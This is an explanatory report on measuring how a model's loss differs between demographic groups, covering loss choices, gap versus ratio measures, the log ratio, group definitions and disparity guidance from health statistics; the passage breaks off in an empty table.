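# Measuring how far a model's loss differs between demographic groups

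## What is a subgroup loss gap?

A subgroup loss gap is the difference between a predictive model's average loss on one group of people and its average loss on another. Loss is a numerical measure of the model's error. For example, someone testing a model that estimates patients' risk of dying can average its loss over everyone in the test data, then separately for women and men, for younger and older people, or for each ethnic group. The group averages usually differ. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, note that standard training methods often produce models that perform well on average but very unevenly across groups.

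In *Fairmetrics*, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) trained a model to predict which patients with respiratory failure would die within 28 days of entering hospital, and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. Its mean squared error was 0.09 for women and 0.08 for men, so the loss gap is 0.01, and the women's loss is about 1.12 times the men's.

### Three common losses

A loss is a rule that takes a prediction and the actual outcome and returns a number, which is larger when the prediction is worse. Let $p$ be the probability the model gave to an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

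- **Zero-one error** is 0 if the model's yes-or-no decision was right and 1 if it was wrong. It needs a cut-off that turns the probability into a decision, often 0.5. Its mean is the ordinary error rate.
- **Squared error** is $(p-y)^2$. For probabilities it also goes by the name Brier score.
- **Log loss** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened: $-\ln p$ if the event occurred and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not.

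The table below applies all three to an event that did happen, with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Probability the model gave | Zero-one error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.980 | 4.605 |

Zero-one error is the same for a confident correct prediction as for a hesitant one. Squared error differs between the two but cannot exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. Between the last two rows, log loss rises fivefold, while squared error nearly triples.

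Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning that a model minimises its expected loss only by stating the true probability. Both therefore rank a perfect forecaster first, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that such losses can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. Since no real model is perfect, the choice of loss can affect which model an evaluator ranks higher.

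### Group loss, overall loss, gap and ratio

Suppose the test data contain $n$ people, of whom $n_g$ belong to group $g$, and write $\ell_i$ for the loss on person $i$. The **group loss** is the mean over the people in the group:

$$L_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i$$

The **overall loss** $L$ is the mean over everyone. If every person belongs to exactly one group, it equals the average of the group losses with group sizes as weights:

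$$L = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$$

For two groups $a$ and $b$ with losses $L_a$ and $L_b$, the **loss gap** is $|L_a - L_b|$, and the **loss ratio** is the higher loss divided by the lower. Equal losses give a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. The gap has the same units as the loss, and the ratio is unitless.

Khani and Liang define the gap, for any loss, as the absolute difference between two groups' expected losses. An expected loss is the mean over the population from which the test data came, so the mean over test cases is an estimate of it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) had earlier used the same construction with zero-one error and squared error in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* The absolute value drops the sign, so the gap does not identify the worse-off group. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) keeps the sign and subtracts one named group's figure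 from the other's.

Ratios need more care because software packages differ in which number they put on top. Fairlearn, a widely used Python toolkit, divides the smaller value by the larger, according to its *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, so its ratios never exceed 1. A loss ratio of 2.00 in the convention used here would be 0.50 in Fairlearn. The R package that Smith and colleagues describe keeps the groups in a fixed order instead, so its ratios can be above or below 1. In their example, it divides the women's figure by the men's.

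### Two choices that are easy to confuse

To report a disparity, an evaluator must choose a loss and a way to compare it across groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call the first the "base metric" and the second the "meta-metric". In this report, they are the loss and the **summary measure**, which is one number computed from the losses of several groups. The two choices are independent, so an evaluator can take the difference or the ratio of either error rates or log losses.

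Changing the loss can change which group looks worse off. In the respiratory-failure example, squared error and the plain error rate were both slightly higher for women (the error rate was 0.13, against 0.12 for men). But among the patients who died, the model failed to predict the deaths of 62% of the men and 38% of the women. This miss rate is also an average of zero-one errors, but only over patients who died. An evaluator who cares mainly about missed deaths would therefore conclude that the model serves men much worse.

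Changing the summary measure changes only how the evaluator condenses the group losses. With two groups, the main choice is between a difference and a ratio. The mean absolute deviation, for example, which is the average distance of the group losses from their mean, is then always half the gap. With three or more groups, the choice matters more because some measures depend only on the two extreme groups and others on all of them. Smith and colleagues restrict their package to two groups partly because they see no clear consensus on how to handle more. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that the most common practice in their field is to give a figure for each group without a summary.

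### Who belongs to which group

The formulas take the groups as given, but in practice someone has to define them, and how they do so depends on the attribute. Žliobaitė (2015) observes in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that a data set can encode gender as a binary variable, ethnicity as a categorical one and age as a number.

**Recorded sex** usually has two categories of similar size, but some entries are missing. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) counts people of unknown sex as male, so its figure for men includes them. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), an audit of software that reviews requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance, uses sex, age and ethnicity only where the clinical documents state them and does not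 fill in missing values. This avoids guessing about individuals, but the comparisons by sex and by ethnicity may then cover somewhat different sets of people, so their group losses need not average to the same overall loss.

**Age** is a number, so the evaluator has to divide people into age groups. A **median split** puts people below the median age in one group and people at or above it in the other. The two groups are usually about equal in size, but whole-number values can make them uneven because everyone who shares the median value has to go in the same group. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane’el and colleagues, 2023) reports a split of a health-literacy score running from 0 to 9 that put 68.8% of participants in the "low" group. Age in years has many more values than that score, so the imbalance is usually slight.

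The larger difficulty is that the cut point differs between data sets. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, used scans from a trial that enrolled smokers and former smokers aged 55 to 74, and the median age in their test data was 62. In the population-health study that counted unknowns as male, about 58% of the entries in the age table are under 35, so the median is also below 35. A median split would put a 60-year-old in the younger half of the first data set and a 36-year-old in the older half of the second. Two papers could therefore both report an "age gap" while comparing quite different groups. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, argued that in medical research generally, splitting at the sample median gives studies different cut points and makes their results hard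 to compare.

A fixed cut avoids the problem but makes the groups unequal in size. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) divides people at age 70, which gives groups of 923 and 1,034, although it splits years of education at the median. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) instead uses several age bands, from under 40 to 85 and over, which show changes across the age range that two halves would average out. Some cuts depend on the data in a less obvious way. *Automatic Cough Analysis for Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) divides people at age 58. About three quarters of its healthy participants are younger than that, but only about 15% of its cancer patients are.

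The median is still a reasonable choice within one data set. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, states that splitting at the median, or at another percentile fixed in advance, introduces no bias. Altman and Royston warn that trying several cut points and keeping the most striking result exaggerates the difference between the groups.

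**Ethnic categories** are more numerous and very unequal in size. In the lung-screening data, 5,523 of 5,911 scans came from White participants and 18 from Native Hawaiian participants, only one of them with a cancer. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) covers 41,364 White patients, 1,966 Asian patients and 4,119 under "Other/Unknown". The "Other/Unknown" category is hard to interpret, but it keeps every patient in the comparison.

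Group labels vary in quality. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites evidence that medical records are less consistent about some racial categories than about others, so a group's average loss may include people who don't belong to the group. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) objects that researchers often adopt racial categories without much thought about their history or whether they suit the assessment. Evaluators also merge categories, often because some contain few people. The insurance audit, for example, reduces ethnicity to White and Non-white.

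### A worked example

In the following invented data set, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for 10,000 test cases, one per person, and its overall log loss is 0.300. A model that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.74 every time would have the same loss. The last column shows each group's size multiplied by its loss.

| Attribute | Group | People | Log loss | People × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
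| Sex | Women | 5,000 | 0.290 | 1,450 |
| | Men | 5,000 | 0.310 | 1,550 |
| Age | Below median | 5,000 | 0.200 | 1,000 |
| | At or above median | 5,000 | 0.400 | 2,000 |
| Ethnicity | A | 8,000 | 0.290 | 2,320 |
| | B | 1,000 | 0.330 | 330 |
| | C | 600 | 0.340 | 204 |
| | D | 300 | 0.350 | 105 |
| | E | 100 | 0.410 | 41 |

For each attribute, the last column sums to 3,000, and dividing that by 10,000 people gives the model's loss, 0.300. This check is worth running on any real table. If it fails, some people are missing from a breakdown, or someone has averaged the group losses without weights. Here, the unweighted mean of the five ethnic groups' losses is 0.344 instead of 0.300.

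Taking the highest and the lowest group loss for each attribute gives the largest gap and the largest ratio.

| Attribute | Highest loss | Lowest loss | Largest gap | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.310 | 0.290 | 0.020 | 1.07 |
| Age | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| Ethnicity | 0.410 | 0.290 | 0.120 | 1.41 |

Both measures put age first, ethnicity second and sex last. The agreement is a feature of these numbers and does not hold in general.

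The distance between a group's loss and the overall loss depends heavily on group sizes. Two equal halves are always the same distance from the overall loss, one above it and one below. Group A, with 80% of the people, is only 0.010 below the overall loss, whereas group E is 0.110 above it. If the developers lowered group E's loss to group A's 0.290, the overall loss would fall from 0.300 to 0.2988. A team that watched only the overall figure would probably dismiss that change as noise.

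The gap also depends on the choice of categories. Merging groups B to E into a single "not A" group of 2,000 people gives a loss of 680/2,000, or 0.340. The ethnic gap drops from 0.120 to 0.050 and the ratio from 1.41 to 1.17, although the model's predictions are the same.

### What these figures leave open

The older half's loss is twice the younger half's, but the table doesn't show why. The model may have learnt less about older people, or their outcomes may be harder to predict from the information available. Chen and colleagues caution that in some domains such a difference may not count as discriminatory. Group E's figure is based on only 100 people, and another hundred might have given a noticeably different one. The table divides people by one attribute at a time, so a reader can't work out the loss for older women or for older members of group B. Members of the same group may also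 have very different losses, and Khani and Liang stress that their measure guarantees nothing about individuals.

It is also unclear whether 0.300 is good. Lin and colleagues point out that a narrow gap is not evidence of fairness when a system performs poorly for every group, so the small difference between women and men is reassuring only if both losses are acceptable. Lum and colleagues argue that no disparity measure can determine how large a gap is too large, or whether sex, age and ethnicity were the right attributes to examine. Both questions require judgement about where and how people will use the model.

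## When do the absolute difference and the ratio disagree?

Suppose the developers of the invented model train a second one and test it on the same 10,000 people. The first model's log loss was 0.20 for people below the median age and 0.40 for the rest. The second model's losses are 0.09 and 0.21.

| | Younger half | Older half | Overall loss | Loss gap | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
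| Second model | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.150 | 0.12 | 2.33 |

The second model is better for both age groups, and its overall loss is half the first model's. The disparity between the groups narrowed when measured by the difference but widened when measured by the ratio, because the older half's loss fell by a larger amount (0.19, against 0.11 for the younger half) but a smaller percentage (47.5%, against 55%).

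### The general condition

If both groups' losses fall by the same percentage, the gap shrinks and the ratio stays the same. If they fall by the same amount, the gap stays the same and the ratio rises. The measures disagree about every improvement between these two cases. For example, if the younger half's loss falls from 0.20 to 0.09, an equal percentage fall would take the older half from 0.40 to 0.18, and an equal absolute fall would take it to 0.29. If the older half ends up below 0.18, both measures improve, and if it ends up above 0.29, both get worse. Between those values, the gap shrinks while the ratio rises, as happens with the second model's 0.21.

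In symbols, let $a$ be the lower loss and $b$ the higher one. Suppose $a$ falls by a proportion $s$ and $b$ by a proportion $t$, and the same group stays worse off. The gap falls if $tb > sa$, and the ratio rises if $t < s$. Both happen when

$$\frac{a}{b} < \frac{t}{s} < 1$$

In the example, $t/s$ is 0.475/0.55, or 0.86, which lies between 0.50 and 1. The further apart the two losses are at the start, the smaller $a/b$ is, and the wider the range of $t/s$ values for which the absolute difference and the ratio disagree.

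Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, derived an equivalent condition for disease rates. When both rates are falling, the ratio falls only if the gap shrinks by more than the original gap times the proportional fall in the lower rate. Here that product is 0.20 × 55%, or 0.11, and the gap shrank by only 0.08, so the ratio rose. When both rates rise, the gap can grow while the ratio falls. If one rate rises and the other falls, the gap and the ratio always move in the same direction.

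They also worked out how often the measures would disagree if both rates rose or fell at random, each by 0 to 100% of its value. Their formulas imply a probability of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a/b)$. This is 2.5% for rates of 0.20 and 0.19, 25% for 0.20 and 0.10, and almost 50% for 0.20 and 0.001. Real models don't improve at random, so these figures only indicate where disagreement is likely.

Within a single model, the absolute difference and the ratio can't disagree about which of two attributes has the larger disparity if each attribute divides people into equal halves. The two groups' losses are then equally far above and below the overall loss, so a larger difference always comes with a larger ratio. The measures can disagree when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose that for one attribute, 10% of people have a loss of 0.390 and the rest 0.290, while for a second attribute, 10% have a loss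 of 0.219 and the rest 0.309. The overall loss is 0.300 in both cases. The first attribute has the larger difference (0.100 against 0.090), but the second has the larger ratio (1.41 against 1.34).

Large disagreements also occur in tests of real systems. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of faces to eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked about hiring, legal and health-care situations to compare how often each group received an adverse answer. On the health-care questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers to 0.9% of the questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, a gap of 0.8 percentage points and a ratio of 9.0. Llama 3.2 Vision gave adverse answers to 58.0% of the questions about men and 46.2% of those about women, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of 1.3. These are rates of adverse answers, not losses,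 but the arithmetic is the same. The researchers reported gaps and ratios together.

### How far apart the two measures can be

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out which combinations of difference and ratio are possible for two groups. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the groups' values on some metric, such as their error rates. The paper's two measures are

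$$e_d = |M_1 - M_0| \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_r = 1 - \min\left\{\frac{M_1}{M_0}, \frac{M_0}{M_1}\right\}$$

with $e_r$ set to 0 if both values are 0. The first is the loss gap. The second is one minus the smaller value over the larger, so 0 means equality on both measures and higher is worse. A loss ratio of $R$, in the convention used here, corresponds to an $e_r$ of $1 - 1/R$. A ratio of 2 therefore gives 0.5, and however large the ratio becomes, $e_r$ never exceeds 1.

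The two are closely related. Writing the 1 in $e_r$ as the larger value divided by itself gives

$$e_r = \frac{\max - \min}{\max} = \frac{e_d}{\max\{M_0, M_1\}}$$

$e_r$ is the gap as a share of the higher loss. It is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50 for the first invented model and 0.12/0.21 ≈ 0.57 for the second.

Yeh and colleagues' first theorem follows directly. If neither value exceeds 1, dividing by the larger one can't make $e_d$ smaller, so

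$$e_d \le e_r \le 1$$

If $e_r$ is small, $e_d$ must therefore be small too, but $e_r$ can take almost any value when $e_d$ is small. In their example, a model predicts whether people will commit crimes. Its false positive rate (the share of non-offenders it wrongly predicts will offend) is 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for White people. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but $e_r$ is 0.5 because the model wrongly labels Black people as high-risk twice as often as White people.

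The second theorem gives tighter limits when both values lie in a known range from $a$ to $b$. For a given difference, $e_r$ is largest when the two values are as low as the range allows ($a$ and $a + e_d$) and smallest when they are as high as it allows ($b - e_d$ and $b$). This gives

$$\frac{e_d}{b} \le e_r \le \frac{e_d}{a + e_d}$$

If two values differ by 0.05 and both lie between 0.01 and 0.41, $e_r$ can be anything from 0.12 to 0.83. If both lie between 0.55 and 0.95, it can only be between 0.05 and 0.08. The two ranges are equally wide, but $e_r$ varies far more in the first because that range is closer to zero.

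A third theorem covers ranges that are narrow relative to their upper end. An evaluator can then estimate $e_r$ from $e_d$ by taking the midpoint of the two limits, with an error of at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a/b)$. This bound is loose; for values between 0.85 and 0.94, it is 0.048, but the largest possible error is about 0.001. In such a range, the choice between difference and ratio matters little in practice.

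### What happened with real data

Yeh and colleagues used two data sets to see which combinations arise in practice. In COMPAS, which contains defendants' criminal records and whether they reoffended within two years, they compared African-American and Caucasian people. In LIAR, which contains statements labeled by whether they were lies, they compared Democratic and Republican speakers. For each data set, they took a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and drew its weights at random between −10 and 10. They did this 1.5 million times and computed $e_d$ and $e_r$ for accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

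For accuracy, the results fell almost on a straight line. Nearly all the accuracies were between 0.3 and 0.7, well away from zero, so the second theorem leaves little room for variation. False positive and false negative rates ran all the way from 0 to 1, and the combinations of $e_d$ and $e_r$ covered much of the area that the first theorem permits. (Accuracy is one minus the error rate, and the next section but one explains why the ratio of accuracies can look so different from the ratio of errors.)

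They then removed race or party, and other inputs that could stand in for them. For the two error rates, this limited the difference, but $e_r$ still ranged from 0 to 1. Their explanation is that a model with access to group membership can decide on that basis alone, giving a false positive rate of 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and that such extreme differences are hard to produce without that access. They infer that some models may satisfy a limit on the difference without any effort to make them fair. That's plausible, but these 1.5 million models had random weights and were never trained. They show which combinations can occur, but trained models may usually produce only a small part of that range.

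Yeh and colleagues therefore trained models as well, in two ways. In the first, they added either $e_d$ or $e_r$ to the training loss as a penalty and trained 100 models at each of 100 penalty weights. The two penalties gave almost the same line of results. This makes sense given the formula above, since a penalty on $e_r$ is a penalty on $e_d$ with a different weight.

The second way used a Seldonian algorithm, which sets a hard limit on unfairness and guarantees with high confidence that the resulting model respects it. Here the choice of measure did matter. With false negative rates on COMPAS, the models under a limit on $e_r$ stayed on a straight line, whereas those under a limit on $e_d$ had widely varying ratios. Both measures had the same six numerical limits, from 0.025 to 0.2. For error rates, however, a limit on $e_r$ is stricter than the same limit on $e_d$, because $e_r$ is never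 smaller than $e_d$. Part of the ratio's advantage therefore comes from its stricter limits. The comparison would have been more even with limits that were equally hard to meet.

### The case for ratios

Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the ratio unless their application gives them a reason to use the difference. They also asked five teams that had published at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness why they had used one or the other in training. All five had chosen the difference because earlier work had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that the popularity of the difference is weak evidence in its favour.

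Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, gives a fuller defence of the ratio. The ratio equals 1 plus the gap divided by the lower loss, so a gap of 0.01 gives a ratio of 1.02 when the losses are 0.50 and 0.51, but a ratio of 2 when they are 0.01 and 0.02. A limit on the gap therefore guarantees a limit on the ratio only if the lower loss has a known minimum above zero. This matters because some researchers apply a fixed threshold to differences. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference in positive prediction rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, while noting that this is only a research convention. Rates of 0.01 and 0.09 would pass, although one is nine times the other.

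Another argument for ratios is that they are easier to compare across tasks, because multiplying every loss by a constant changes the gap but not the ratio. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) gives the same reason, and both papers add that ratios fit the "80% rule" in US employment practice. Under that rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of another group's is evidence of discrimination. The legal argument is weaker for losses, because the rule concerns favourable outcomes such as being hired and does not imply that a loss ratio of 1.25 is the right limit for a model's errors.

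Than also considers the situation of the two invented models, where both groups improve but one improves by a larger percentage. He argues that the shrinking gap then hides a growing inequality. Moonesinghe and Beckles call the same pattern some progress towards reducing disparities, though not enough to reduce the relative disparity. Than agrees with them on the arithmetic but differs on whether inequality means extra harm or proportional harm. Neither the gap nor the ratio shows that older people's own loss has fallen by almost half, which also matters to them.

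### Problems with a general preference for ratios

Yeh and colleagues overstate the result in one sentence, where they write that a classifier fair within a tolerance $T$ on the ratio is also fair on the difference within any tolerance smaller than $T$. The theorem supports this only for tolerances of $T$ or larger. For example, error rates of 0.45 and 0.50 give an $e_r$ of 0.10 and an $e_d$ of 0.05, so they meet a tolerance of 0.10 on both measures but fail a tolerance of 0.02 on the difference.

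The theorem also requires values of at most 1. Error rates and squared errors of probabilities always satisfy this, but log loss can exceed 1. If two groups have log losses of 2.0 and 2.6, $e_d$ is 0.60 but $e_r$ is only 0.23, so a model can meet a limit of 0.25 on the ratio measure while the difference is more than twice that limit. Losses this high would be very poor for a yes-or-no prediction, where always answering 0.5 gives 0.693, but they are ordinary when there are many possible outcomes. Spreading the probability evenly over ten outcomes, for example, gives a log loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

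Ratios are also unstable near zero. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, point out that as both error rates approach zero, their difference does too, but their ratio can approach 2, 10 or any other value, depending on how fast each rate falls. They expect this to matter more as classifiers become more accurate. If exactly one rate is zero, the ordinary ratio is undefined and $e_r$ is always 1, whether the other rate is 0.001 or 0.9.

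A single answer could greatly change InternVL3's ratio of 9.0. Khazaie and colleagues had 171 Asian faces and six health-care questions with an adverse option, which makes 1,026 answers, so a rate of 0.1% is about one adverse answer. A second would have roughly halved the ratio but reduced the gap by only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals.

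To remedy this, Than suggests dividing the higher loss by the lower loss or a fixed floor $c$, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.01, losses of 0.0001 and 0.0005 give 0.05 instead of 5, so a trivial disparity no longer looks serious. Losses of 0.0001 and 0.2 give 20 instead of 2,000, which is still alarming. However, someone has to choose the floor, and when the lower loss is below it, the result is no longer a ratio between the groups' losses.

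### The case for differences

The main advantage of the difference is that it measures extra harm. If one group's error rate is 0.01 higher than another's, the model makes 1,000 more errors per 100,000 people in that group than it would at the other group's rate, whether the rates are 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.50 and 0.51. The ratio alone doesn't give this number. A ratio of 1.5 means 50 extra errors per 100,000 people if the lower rate is 0.001, but 15,000 if it is 0.3. Someone deciding which of several disparities to fix first would usually want to know the number of extra errors. With squared error or log loss, the difference is the extra loss per person, which is harder to interpret but can still be summed across people.

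Developers could also meet a ratio target by making the model worse for everybody. For example, adding 0.10 to error rates of 0.01 and 0.02 gives 0.11 and 0.12, which leaves the gap at 0.01 but lowers the ratio from 2.00 to 1.09. Something like this may have happened in Yeh and colleagues' experiment. With false positive rates on COMPAS, the models under the ratio limit tended to have a smaller $e_r$ at the same $e_d$ than the models under the difference limit. Since $e_r$ is $e_d$ divided by the higher rate, the higher false positive rate must have been larger in the models under the ratio limit. A difference target has a similar problem, because developers can shrink either measure by harming only the better-served group.

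Nine years before Yeh and colleagues, Žliobaitė reached the opposite recommendation after comparing measures on simulated decisions with a set amount of discrimination. When only 10% of decisions were favourable and 90% of people belonged to the protected group, the ratios indicated severe discrimination although the data contained almost none. With 90% of decisions favourable and a protected group of the same size, the plain difference was close to zero even when discrimination was close to the maximum. Žliobaitė therefore recommended dividing the difference by the largest value it could take given the overall rate of favourable decisions, and using the plain difference only when groups and outcomes were fairly balanced. These results concern decisions, not losses, and depend on how the simulation defines the true amount of discrimination, but they show that either measure can mislead when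 the data are very unbalanced.

On this evidence, Yeh and colleagues' preference for the ratio is reasonable when error rates are low but are calculated from many errors, because one group's rate can easily be double another's even when the difference is small. The preference doesn't hold as a general rule. Their advice to people who use the difference, which is to report both measures, is easier to defend.

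### The log ratio

Žliobaitė also objects that ratios are asymmetric. If an evaluator always divides the women's loss by the men's, a ratio of 2 means that women's loss is twice as high, and a ratio of 1/2 means that men's is. The two disparities are equally large, but 2 is one unit away from equality and 1/2 is only half a unit away. Averaging them gives 1.25, which wrongly suggests that women are worse off overall.

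Taking the logarithm solves this. The **log ratio** of two losses is

$$\ln\frac{L_a}{L_b} = \ln L_a - \ln L_b$$

The log ratio is 0 when the losses are equal, 0.69 when their ratio is 2 and −0.69 when it is 1/2, so opposite disparities cancel when averaged. The sign shows which group is worse off, and an evaluator who doesn't need the sign can take the absolute value. Using the log ratio doesn't resolve the disagreement between the ratio and the difference. It rises from 0.69 to 0.85 across the two invented models, just as the ordinary ratio rises. For any pair of losses, the absolute log ratio, the loss ratio and $e_r$ give the same ranking.

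In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) used both the log ratio and the absolute difference to study how public agencies distribute scarce resources such as housing. They compared the share of each subgroup that receives the resource as the budget grows. They added a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero, but warn against interpreting the result when a share is actually zero.

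In one example, 40% of one subgroup and 1% of another receive help. The difference is 0.39 and the log ratio is 3.69. A slightly larger budget raises both shares by one percentage point, to 41% and 2%. The difference is still 0.39, but the log ratio falls to 3.02 because the first subgroup is now about 20 times as likely to receive help as the second, instead of 40 times.

Moon and Guha also applied two rules to shelter data from a large North American city. One rule serves all families before any single adults, which favours refugees because more of them are in families. While the budget covers only families, the absolute difference between refugees and non-refugees grows with each extra place, but the log ratio stays at its maximum. When there are places for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees receive one. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees are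 26% more likely to get a place. A second rule, which reserves a fixed share of places for each category, reduces that 26% to 13%. Moon and Guha suggest that the small difference may reassure a policymaker, while people waiting for housing are more likely to notice the relative chances. They connect this claim with ethnographic research, but their calculations don't test it.

In a follow-up, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derived how the log ratio behaves when a system selects everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. They assumed that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread but different means. As the cut-off $t$ rises, the log ratio of the groups' selection rates grows roughly in proportion to

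$$t \cdot \rho \cdot \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' average underlying risk and $\rho$ measures how accurately the scores rank people. The log ratio also rose with scarcity in data from a Toronto child welfare agency and a US cancer registry, although the researchers varied $\rho$ by adding noise to existing scores and not by comparing better and worse models.

Once the cut-off is high, the absolute difference moves the other way and shrinks, because both selection rates approach zero. The table below uses the normal distributions from the simulation, with means of 0.8 and 0.3, and perfectly accurate scores.

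| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Difference (points) | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 | 2.28% | 0.62% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.30 |
| 3.8 | 0.135% | 0.023% | 0.11 | 5.8 | 1.76 |

The same can happen with a model's errors. A false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whose score exceeds the cut-off. If those people's scores are distributed in this way, raising the cut-off shrinks the difference in false positive rates but increases the ratio. Two evaluators could then disagree about whether raising the cut-off made the model fairer, if one uses the difference and the other uses the ratio.

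If two groups have unequal losses, a reader can calculate both from the gap $G$ and the loss ratio $R$. The lower loss is $G/(R-1)$, and the higher one is $R$ times that. For the second invented model, the lower loss is 0.12/1.333 = 0.09, and the higher one is 0.21. The result is sensitive to rounding when the ratio is close to 1. For women and men in the first model, the rounded values of 0.020 and 1.07 give a lower loss of 0.286 instead of 0.290, so it is safer to publish the losses themselves.

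## What have health statistics and face recognition testing learnt about the choice?

Health statisticians and face recognition testers have both written guidance on choosing between differences and ratios. Health agencies mostly advise reporting both. The testers rely more on ratios, because the error rates they compare can be tiny and still differ between groups by a factor of 50.

### How health agencies define the measures

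A fact sheet from the CDC, the US government's public health agency, defines a **rate difference** and a **rate ratio**. These correspond to the loss gap and the loss ratio, except that the analyst always measures from a chosen comparison group, such as the one with the lowest rate. According to the fact sheet, no measure is a gold standard, and the literature recommends using both an absolute and a relative one.

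Their example, a table of HIV cases, happens to illustrate why. Black people had 13.9 cases per 100,000. Two groups shared the lowest rounded rate, 0.5: White people (425 cases among 80 million) and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders (one case among 213,000). The ratio, calculated from unrounded rates, is about 26 with White people as the comparison group and about 30 with Pacific Islanders, but the difference is 13.4 per 100,000 with either group. Without the one Pacific Islander case, the second ratio would be undefined, while the difference would rise only to 13.9.

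Healthy People 2030, the US government's set of health objectives for the decade, uses six measures of disparity (Huang, Uribe and Talih, 2024, *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities*). The programme's statisticians compare each group with the group that has the best rate, the highest rate with the lowest, and the best rate with the average of all the others. They calculate each comparison as a difference and as a ratio, always dividing the larger number by the smaller. The previous edition had four measures, three ratios and one difference, and the programme added two differences so that every ratio has a matching one. HHS's public explanation, *About Disparities Data*, still covers only the older four.

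The World Health Organization's *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality*, part of its book on monitoring health inequality, gives the same advice and adds a rule about wording that also applies to error rates. If coverage of a treatment is 80% in one group and 40% in another, it is "40 percentage points higher" or "100% higher" in the first group, but never "40% higher".

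The overall rate limits how large each measure can be. For two groups of equal size and an overall rate of 1%, the difference can't exceed 2 percentage points (rates of 0% and 2%), but the ratio has no limit. At an overall rate of 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1.67 (rates of 100% and 60%). Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) studied how the overall level relates to both measures in 43 developing countries in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* cites that work and describes low relative inequality in a country with high child mortality as "a necessity, not an accomplishment". A low overall rate instead limits the difference. A very accurate model can't have a large difference in error rates between two equal halves of the population, so a small difference is weak evidence that its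 developers did anything for the worse-served half.

### Real trends where the measures disagree

Deaths from prostate cancer in the United States fell among both Black and White men between 1990 and 2005. Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, report the difference and the ratio between the two groups' death rates for both years. The 1990 death rates below are calculated from that year's difference and ratio.

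| | Black men, deaths per 100,000 | White men, deaths per 100,000 | Rate difference | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 78 | about 36 | 42.3 | 2.18 |
| 2005 | 54.0 | 22.7 | 31.3 | 2.38 |

As with the two invented models, the worse-off group's rate fell by a larger amount (about 24 deaths per 100,000, against 13) but a smaller percentage (30.8%, against 36.4%). The difference between the two rates therefore shrank by 26%, while their ratio rose. Harper and colleagues point out that some studies had used only the ratio and concluded that the inequality grew during the 1990s.

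Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, found the same pattern in infant deaths. They compared the infant death rates of four groups of mothers with the rate for Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, which was the lowest (6.6 per 1,000 births in 1990 and 4.9 in 2000). Their relative measure is the percentage by which a group's rate exceeds the lowest rate, so a ratio of 2 would be 100%.

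| Mothers | Difference per 1,000 births, 1990 | 2000 | Percentage difference, 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
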